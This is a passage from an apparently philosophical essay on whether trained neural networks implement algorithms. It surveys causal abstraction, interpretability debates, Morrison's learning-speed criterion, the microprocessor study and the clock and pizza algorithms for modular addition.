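The most common response to the theorem is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, as p and q were. Rotations are a special case. A reasonable argument for this restriction is that a unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum reveals. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they use linear regression to match brain recordings to a model.

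The results for Pythia also favour linear maps. In the largest model, rotations approached perfect accuracy only as the model learned the task, while the most complex maps were near perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. However, a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may be learning part of the task.

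Allowing only linear maps could also make us miss algorithms that a system does implement. Róbert Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. No linear map separates the two. Other researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. It isn't clear that these are counterexamples to linearity, since a linear map can pick out a plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, but that may only be because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

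A more serious problem is that linear maps can also find things that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra unit that is −1 when a sentence is about a man and 1 when it is about a woman. Nothing in the model uses this unit. The model also has a signal n for grammatical number, and it writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. For "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", n is −1 because both subjects are singular.

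A simple linear map can connect the two. Let g be the value of the extra unit, and describe the model's state by g and m, where m = n − 2g. The sentence about the man becomes (−1, 1) and the sentence about the woman becomes (1, −3). If we swap the woman's g into the man's sentence and leave m alone, we get (1, 1). Converting back gives n = m + 2g = 3, and the model writes "the man next to the counter are". The verb is plural because the map changed the number signal, with gender determining only when it did so, but the experiment seems to show that gender controls the verb.

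The same thing happened in real models. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they made the gender of the subject control the verb in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Nobody would believe that explanation, since the unmodified model doesn't write "the woman are". Their second case, the carry in two-digit addition, is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, gets over 99% of these sums right, and other researchers had suggested that it might carry ones as schoolchildren do. Searches using rotations had not found a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map produced one that passed the usual test. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps generally had the predicted effect.

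They give two reasons to think that this variable was also an illusion. First, the map had joined two perpendicular directions in the model's activations. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other changed the answer by ten. With other maps, they could join the same carry signal to changes of amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if the model were using that signal to carry. Second, when they deleted both directions from the activations, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. If the model had needed this variable to carry, it should have got many of the sums wrong after the deletion. Language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the second test is strong evidence but not proof.

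Researchers had argued about a similar case before. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and others showed that a swap can change a network's output through a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that such a swap may still be legitimate, and that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the network. The carry variable makes this reply harder to accept, because it lets us control the model's answers but would mislead someone who wanted to know how the model adds.

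### Letting new inputs decide

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion that every network implements every suitable algorithm, but they deny that this makes algorithmic explanation trivial. If we only want to know how to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, they think even a strange map gives us all we need. The theorem then shows how to control the network, at least in principle. But we usually want to know what the system will do with inputs we haven't tried, and most of these implementations won't help us predict that.

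Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she makes three comparisons. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows, because she can feed the arrows into the comparison she already uses for faces. If she fails, she was not comparing objects in general, even if our explanation fitted everything she had done before. The circuit that computes its answer in one go gives us no reason to expect success with arrows, although it implements the same algorithm.

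This approach also lets us ascribe an algorithm to a system that follows it imperfectly. Suppose a network makes the three comparisons but treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network exactly. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, with the exception counted as a mistake, because simple algorithms tend to be more useful for prediction.

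Sutter and colleagues have evidence that new inputs can expose an empty alignment. In their main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When they trained the map with one set of names and tested it with another, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model at all. With the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one worked fairly well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the theorem had seemed to rule out.

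Explanations found in this way can also predict what a model will do. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables inside language models. One task was to say whether a price falls between two others. Knowing where the variables were helped to predict how the models would behave on variations of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. It helped even on variations that could mislead other methods of prediction. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it applied the algorithm it already used to the new question. If the maps were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect them to help with prediction.

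Some philosophers would also require the matched parts of the system to represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. This could exclude many strange maps. But on a common view, what an internal state represents depends on its causal role, and therefore on which algorithm the system implements. If every network implements every algorithm, then on this view its states represent too many things as well. The requirement helps only if we can tell what a state represents without first knowing which algorithm the system implements.

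The appeal to new inputs holds up better than the restriction to linear maps, which can hide real variables and still let in false ones. New inputs count against the claim that gender controls the verb, because the unmodified model doesn't write "the woman are". But they don't count against the false carry variable, because an algorithm that carries predicts correct sums and Llama 3.1 nearly always produces them. Deleting that variable exposed it as false. If the model still adds correctly afterwards, some part that the explanation leaves out must be producing the sums.

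Further evidence suggests that researchers should test the parts of a system that an explanation leaves out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, collected ten systems with agreed explanations and made altered versions for which the explanations were wrong. They then tried over thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Only scores based on interventions reliably separated the right explanations from the wrong ones, and only if they included interventions on parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Their own score sometimes needed as few as 30 interventions. But they built the mappings by hand, so they didn't test whether the score would catch a mapping trained to pass it.

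Even both tests together can't decide between some algorithms. XOR has only four possible inputs, so once a network has learned them, the only new inputs to try are slightly noisy versions of those four. To choose among the thousands of explanations of such a network, we would need another criterion, such as how quickly it learned or a preference for shorter descriptions.

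## Networks without matching parts: learning speed, or no algorithm at all

Mechanists and defenders of causal abstraction both look inside a system for something that corresponds to each step of an algorithm. In most trained neural networks, nobody has found it. Morrison (2024) complains in *Algorithms for Neural Networks* that this approach has explained only a handful of circuits, in a few networks and for a few tasks. With a flexible enough alignment map, researchers can always find matching parts, but they may find them in a random network too. Better tools may reveal the real parts, but some philosophers and cognitive scientists concluded decades ago that networks don't work by following algorithms, or at least not the kind that psychologists propose.

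### Rules that a network obeys without containing them

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that rules can describe a network's behaviour even though nothing in the network contains them. One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as whether the current rises or falls when a resistance goes up. No part of the network stored Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, and no step applied it. Yet given a consistent question and enough time, the network produced answers that obeyed the law. Given less time or a contradictory question, it settled on an answer that satisfied as many of its small constraints as possible.

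Smolensky thought psychologists' rules approximate what networks do, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. An exact account would have to describe the activations of individual units, which usually stand for something finer than the concepts in a psychologist's rule. He called this level of description subsymbolic.

Patricia and Paul Churchland rejected the idea that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 post that Philosophy News republished, describes Paul's alternative. A layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. If a network learns to sort faces into male and female, each group comes to occupy its own region, with ambiguous faces near the border. On Churchland's view, concepts are such regions, and thinking is the transformation of one list of activations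 into the next. The post applies this to language models. If reasoning is also the transformation of activations, as Churchland held, this counters the common argument that these models don't reason because reasoning follows logical steps.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a related argument in 1990. They trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. Because the same weights held everything the network had learned, Ramsey and his colleagues argued that it made no sense to ask which stored belief had produced a given answer. If a network's steps overlap in the same way, we can't intervene on one step alone.

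In 2007 Ramsey added that many internal states researchers call representations only pass on the effects of earlier causes. A gun's firing pin, for example, moves when someone pulls the trigger, but it doesn't represent the trigger. If algorithms have to operate on representations, a chain of such states doesn't run an algorithm.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson kept representations but gave up rules. In one of their examples, a basketball player decides whether to pass based on the other players' positions, the score and whatever else happens to matter. Horgan and Tienson doubted that any program could specify in advance what would be relevant. They thought a network could settle on a decision without such a program.

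These arguments count against the rules of 1980s psychology more than against algorithms in general. Researchers can still find and change a quantity spread over many units, as Geiger and others did by rotating the activations of a network that compared pairs of objects. Paul Churchland's transformations are also steps, though an algorithm made of them would only restate the network's weights. The interesting claim is that a network runs no algorithm that is much shorter than its weights and has steps we could state in terms of things like resistances or teammates. That could be true when a network recognises faces but not when it does arithmetic.

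### Explaining a network by its training

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the observation that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

They suggest explaining the network by what we do understand, including its architecture (how its units are arranged and connected), its objective (the measure of success that training improves) and its learning rule (how training adjusts the weights). Researchers already do this when they publish. The papers on AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, describe all three, along with the source of the training data.

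Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone will find an equally short account of what the trained network does. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, even though 255,168 games are possible. People have long tried to reduce Go to rules in instruction books, with little success, and any short list leaves out many rules that would improve a player's game. Object recognition seems more like Go. We couldn't have worked out from a general principle that balloons can be rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. In 2019 researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't read even the compressed versions.

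The same argument applies to brains. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, and most of our 20,000 or so genes probably encode nothing specific to the brain. The rules by which a brain develops and learns may therefore be short enough to understand, even if the results of a lifetime's learning are not. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists studying the brain to ask "how it learns to work".

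They also reject a popular analogy with gases. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and past events soon stop affecting them. But each neuron may be unique, and its state may reflect events going back to the animal's birth.

This is a good argument against expecting a short description that could reproduce everything the network does, but a weaker one against explaining one ability at a time. A network might add by carrying, which takes a few lines to describe, and also store thousands of unrelated facts about balloons. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, argues that Lillicrap and Kording are concerned with whether scientists can use a theory, which is different from whether the theory explains anything. Scientists' ability to use a theory changes as they develop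 new tools and concepts, and a correct explanation may be long.

### Hard tasks and similar solutions

The training recipe describes how to make a network but doesn't explain why the network has its features. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, look for that explanation in the task the network performs. We can explain a feature by showing that few networks of the same kind could do the task without it, just as we can explain why several lineages of animals evolved similar fins by pointing out that swimming favours certain shapes.

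Many neurons in V1, an early visual area of the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately while keeping its overall activity low. Its units also came to respond to edges, though nobody had designed them to. The need to transmit images accurately with little activity helps explain why V1 has edge detectors, but it doesn't provide a procedure for seeing.

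Cao and Yamins's main case is a deeper network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers found that weighted sums of its units predicted how neurons in monkeys' visual areas would respond to images. Intermediate layers best predicted responses in V4, an intermediate area, and later layers best predicted those in the inferior temporal cortex, which comes after V4. Untrained networks, layers matched to the wrong areas, and even an idealised model given each object's correct category all predicted the responses less well. Since the training had used no brain recordings, Cao and Yamins think the match would be a wild coincidence unless the same constraints had shaped both the network and the brain.

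Cao and Yamins expect such matches mainly for difficult tasks, because of what they call the contravariance principle. Task A counts as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Then A has no more solutions than B, and usually fewer. Many very different networks can tell two plain shapes apart, but far fewer can recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, but they use it to warn that neuroscientists who simplify a task to make it easier to study may end up with many dissimilar models that all fit the data.

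However, fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike, since ten networks can differ as much as a thousand. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) supplies part of the missing argument. Suppose that, in each of two consecutive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations exactly into another's. A ReLU unit produces a kink where its input crosses zero, and the map can't remove that kink. So each unit whose kink affects the task must match one particular unit in the other network, apart from a change of scale. If the task requires at least 80 such units in a layer of 100, at least 80% of that layer's units have a match. Yamins and Nayebi also proved that, for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, a linear match at the last layer forces a match at all earlier layers.

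The theorems apply best to networks with few spare units, and they compare networks only with each other, so two networks could match unit for unit without our knowing what either does. The evidence from brains is also mixed. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sexton and Love in which activity from even early visual areas could replace a network's activations only at a high layer. This counts against matching successive layers to successive brain areas.

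Morrison lists Cao and Yamins among those who deny that we can understand networks in terms of algorithms, but they say only that a clear breakdown into simpler functions may not be available. They still want a model's parts to correspond to parts of the brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes their requirement, 3M++, as a version of Kaplan and Craver's 3M that allows for abstraction, so the model's internal structure needn't be identical to the brain's.

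### The dispute over large language models

Researchers met the same doubts when they tried to explain much larger networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers want an account of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A shorter account would also leave out rare cases that no simple rule handles, which are often the dangerous ones.

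They also point to a poor track record. In one study, saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when researchers tried a different set of texts. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those units explained less of the model's performance when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

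Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can strengthen or suppress, for example to make a model more honest. The search for parts can also include such patterns, since causal abstraction allows an algorithm's variable to correspond to a pattern across a whole layer. Hendrycks and Hiscott differ mainly in wanting to control these patterns without first working out the procedure that uses them.

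Some interpretability researchers have since lowered their aims. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had argued in April 2025 for more work on mechanisms. But that December, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they would work less on fully reverse-engineering networks and more on specific safety problems where they could measure progress. The same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original ambition and pointed to progress in finding simpler circuits that still matched what networks do.

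The argument from size has the same weakness as the argument from Go, since an explanation of one ability needn't capture the whole model. It also assumes that networks don't find compact solutions when these exist, but sometimes they do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly succeeds on new ones. Measures of its internal complexity usually fall at the same time, as if it had replaced a list of answers with a rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and conjecture that people can understand all the algorithms that let networks generalise. This conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is as much an assumption as the pessimism of Hendrycks and Hiscott.

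Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, takes a position between them. Networks can fit data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to unify these solutions unless training strongly favours simpler ones. If this is right, we should expect some networks to use a single algorithm and others to use collections of local solutions, as in language models that add by combining many partial rules.

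### Learning speed as evidence of an algorithm

Morrison, a philosopher at Barnard College, thinks cognitive scientists would lose too much by giving up on algorithms, and proposes a different way to find them. Under his "learning aptitude definition", whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how quickly it learns other input-output mappings. People learn tennis faster if they already play badminton, because they can reuse some of what they know. Likewise, the algorithm a network already uses should make some new mappings easier to learn than others.

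This could distinguish the double-first and add-first procedures, which no test of outputs can do. Suppose we want to change the function from 2x + 2 to a new one by adjusting the numbers in the procedure:

| New function | Starting from "double, then add 2" | Starting from "add 1, then double" |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | One change: multiply by 4 | Two changes: add 0.5, multiply by 4 |
| 4x + 4 | Two changes: multiply by 4, add 4 | One change: multiply by 4 |

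A double-first network should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and an add-first network should learn 4x + 4 faster. A network that had memorised separate answers for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have to change all four answers in either case, so it should learn both equally fast. Morrison compares the numbers in the procedure to knobs. We can't point to these numbers in the network, because they emerge from the way training adjusts many weights at once, but he considers them no less real.

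Morrison tried this on two networks, each with one input unit, hidden layers of 8, 4 and 8 units, and one output unit. They started from different random weights. He trained both on 2x + 2 until their error fell below 0.1, then retrained them on 4x + 2, 4x + 4, 8x + 2, 8x + 8, 12x + 2 and 12x + 12. The first network's error fell faster on 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12, and the second's on the other three. By Morrison's definition, the first network doesn't use the double-first procedure but might use the add-first one, and the reverse holds for the second.

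In 2025, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters repeated the experiment with 100 networks and six pairs of new functions in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*. They assigned a network to a procedure if, in at least five of the six pairs, it was faster at learning the function that procedure favours. They classed 13 networks as double-first and 54 as add-first, and left 33 unclassified. If each comparison had been a coin toss, each network would have had a 22% chance of being classified, and the chance of classifying 67 or more would have been less than one in ten trillion.

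That calculation rules out luck, but not other causes. The six pairs are very similar, since each compares a function like 8x + 2 with one like 8x + 8. Anything that makes a network learn one of the two faster will probably have the same effect in the other pairs, whether or not it has to do with an algorithm.

Looking inside the networks did not reveal the same groups. Both 2x and x + 1 could be read perfectly from every hidden layer, which is unsurprising because each is a simple linear function of the input. Similarities between the networks' activations did not separate the groups, and similarities between their weights separated them only slightly. Morrison and colleagues also trained decoders to predict a network's group from its 101 weights and biases. The best decoder was right 65% of the time, while always guessing "add-first" would have been right for 54% of the networks. The groups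 did not differ reliably in accuracy either, even on inputs far outside the training range.

They found similar splits in image classifiers. Sixty networks learned to sort four shapes, such as squares and circles, into two groups. A network could use one joint detector for both shapes in a group, or a separate detector for each. Separate detectors should make it easier to learn a new grouping, because the network can already tell all four shapes apart. By this test, 29 networks had joint detectors and 24 had separate ones. In a third experiment, with three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

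### Dependence on the learning rule

Morrison and colleagues also describe a tiny network for which the two kinds of evidence conflict. It multiplies the input by one weight, multiplies a constant 1 by another, and adds the results. Both weights are 2, so it computes 2x + 2, and its parts match the double-first procedure. With an ordinary learning rule, it learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. But if the learning rule also penalises any difference between the two weights, the network learns 4x + 4 faster, because 4x + 4 requires two weights of 4, while 4x + 2 requires weights of 4 and 2. Morrison's definition then makes it an add-first network, even though it had the same weights and did the same calculations when retraining began.

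Morrison accepts that a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and its training data, and argues that this is less objectionable than it first appears. But the example also suggests that learning speed doesn't measure the order of the steps. Consider a third procedure, which multiplies the input by a stored number and then adds the same stored number. If the number is 2, this gives 2x + 2. Changing it to 4 gives 4x + 4, so this procedure needs only one change, like the add-first procedure, even though it multiplies first. A network that learns 4x + 4 quickly may likewise multiply before it adds, with two numbers that tend to change together.

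Networks that can't learn raise another difficulty. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that their method couldn't identify the algorithm of a fixed network, such as one that might be responsible for low-level vision. This is harmless if learning speed is only a way to identify algorithms, because researchers can use other evidence. But if a network's algorithm is defined by its learning speed, then freezing the network's weights would mean it no longer implemented an algorithm. That is hard to accept, because the network would go on doing exactly the same calculations for every input.

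Morrison could reply that the definition concerns how quickly the network would learn if we unfroze it. But we would then have to choose a learning rule, and the tiny network shows that different rules can give different answers. Marr's cash register never learns either, yet it clearly implements an algorithm for addition. A defender could limit the definition to neural networks, but "implements an algorithm" would then mean different things for a cash register and a brain.

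The 2025 paper is more cautious than the definition, because it leaves open whether learning speed is evidence about parts not yet found or is itself what makes a claim about a network's algorithm true. In a December 2025 talk, Morrison presented learning speed as a way to identify the algorithms that cognitive psychologists propose. That seems the better use, because learning speed is a further effect that a proposed algorithm should predict, like Sternberg's response times, and it can reveal differences between systems with identical outputs.

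### Why a network works and how it works

The 100 networks shared a training recipe (the same architecture, objective, learning rule and target function) but started from different random weights. The recipe explains why they all turn 3 into roughly 8, but not why some learned 4x + 4 faster and others learned 4x + 2 faster. If those differences reflect different algorithms, then knowing the recipe isn't enough to know which algorithm a network uses.

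Cao and Yamins could answer that they would expect many solutions for a task as easy as 2x + 2. Two numbers are enough to compute it, and these networks had 101. For a hard task and a network with little spare capacity, the recipe might allow only one algorithm. Even then, we could know that there was only one without knowing what it was. For example, someone could prove that all strong Go networks of a certain size choose moves in the same way and still be unable to say how.

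Colaço and colleagues recommend stating which feature of a model is meant to provide the explanation, since the model's training may explain one phenomenon and its layers another. Cao and Yamins state that a task's constraints answer a "why" question, while Lillicrap and Kording suggest setting the "how" question aside because it may be too hard.

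## What researchers found when they traced real computations

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip the way neuroscientists study a brain. Engineers understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their answers.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. The resulting simulation shows the state of every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. Jonas and Kording started three games on it, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three kinds of behaviour.

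Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

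Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what an animal can't do once that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that only that game needs while starting up. A researcher who didn't know this might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

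Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors looked like brightness detectors because the rate at which they switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.

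Other methods gave a mix of true and false results. Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, which is correct but explains little about how the chip processes information.

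Jonas and Kording could tell which findings were true only because they already knew how the chip works. Neuroscientists who get similar results from a brain can't check them this way. This seems a good reason to test methods on systems with known explanations, as Méloux, Pimentel and others later did with their ten systems.

The experiment doesn't rule out recovering a chip's algorithm by experiment. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. They also think someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to part of the chip might have found an adder by looking for one. Researchers who study small neural networks have mostly worked like this, choosing one simple task and guessing which algorithms could perform it.

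### Adding on a circle

The best-known example is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with 113 hours instead of 12. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right too.

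When they looked inside, they found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. An ordinary clock is enough to show the procedure. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. For 8 these are −0.5 and −0.87, and for 6 they are −1 and 0. Two standard identities then give the coordinates of the combined angle:

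cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

This is the point at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step for subtracting 12, because going all the way round a circle leads back to the same point.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 both score 0.87. To widen the gap, the network repeats the calculation on other circles, where the numbers are in a different order. Suppose each hour on a second circle is 150 degrees instead of 30. Then 1 and 3 are a long way from 2 and score −0.87. If we add the scores from the two circles, the correct answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and no other number gets more than 1.

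With 113 hours there are 56 possible circles, and the network relied on five. Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five made them slightly better.

This network showed grokking, which means it suddenly succeeded on new sums after a long period of memorising. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could see that the change inside the network was gradual. It built the five circles between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while it was still failing on new sums. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply only afterwards, as it lost the memorised answers.

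### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can use a different procedure. Using a clock with 59 hours, they compared two transformers that differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it averaged the two numbers' points on the circle.

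On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, and the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through these two points, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle. Twice 210 is 420, which is the same direction as 60, and twice 30 is also 60, the position of 2 on the clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the disc into slices. They use the name "clock algorithm" for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found.

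The pizza algorithm has a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre, which lies on every line. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the network can't tell that the first pair makes 8 and the second makes 10. More generally, the score for an answer c is

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

where A, B and C are the angles of the two numbers and the answer. The clock algorithm's score is only the second part. The first part makes the pizza algorithm less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

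No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some are nearly opposite. The network makes up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

In this network, the score for the correct answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were, as it would if the network used the pizza algorithm. It depended on this much less in the ordinary transformer. The pizza algorithm also suits a ReLU network well because it needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, while the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs together. Zhong and colleagues found other networks that ran several copies of the pizza algorithm at once, and some that didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all.

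They had shown that one layer of the network doubles the angle by trying every possible input, but they had not found out how the layer does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the layer as an approximate calculation of an integral, the area under a curve. Each unit contributes roughly one thin rectangle to the area. So the single step "double the angle" in the pizza algorithm is itself a long calculation, just as taking a remainder can consist of many subtractions.

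### Whether these are one algorithm

Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are not really rivals. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old method for splitting up such sums. To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, we can use their remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Dividing by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, so the answer is 2.

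This doesn't work for 113 or 59, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar but approximate. On each circle, a unit responds to a group of neighbouring numbers that includes the answer. A single group leaves many possible answers, but groups from different circles share few numbers besides the correct one.

This account implies that a network needs only a few circles, and that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the number of hours. Researchers tested this and found the pattern in networks described as clocks, networks described as pizzas, and networks with no attention. When the number of hours was 66, which is not prime, the networks also tended to use circles that divide it exactly.

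But the account is less specific than the clock and pizza algorithms, because it leaves open how a network combines its two inputs on each circle. The remainder version of Euclid's algorithm is similarly less specific than the subtraction version. So the account alone doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the networks are alike in detail too. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues trained and looked at the first layer of units after attention. In both, the units' inputs formed a filled disc, as expected if the network adds the two points, rather than the bare circle the clock algorithm would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. They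 also proved that the clock can't arise under certain conditions on how the units line up with the two inputs, and found that trained networks nearly always meet these conditions.

This is good evidence that the ordinary transformer doesn't multiply its inputs in the way the clock algorithm requires. Small differences between the architectures were statistically significant, and Zhong and colleagues had found that the networks' outputs depend to different degrees on the distance between the inputs. But these now look more like differences of degree than signs of two separate algorithms. Nanda and colleagues' description of the network's final scores can still be right, because both procedures end by comparing the combined angle with each possible answer.

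Two papers extend the approach to other tasks. Networks that multiply on a clock had seemed to need nearly every possible circle, which suggested a method that was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which earlier researchers arranged the numbers. On a 7-hour clock, for instance, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. When the numbers are in order of their exponents, the network uses only a few circles and multiplies by adding angles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that takes in and produces images of numbers.

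The multiplication result is a reason not to conclude too quickly that a network has no simple algorithm, because a researcher may have looked for the wrong kind of pattern.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, so they are less likely to develop one tidy procedure. Three studies of how they add seem at first to disagree.

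In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and others concluded that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. They found units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer that lies within a certain range or is even. Each unit makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely, and together the units usually make the correct answer the most likely.

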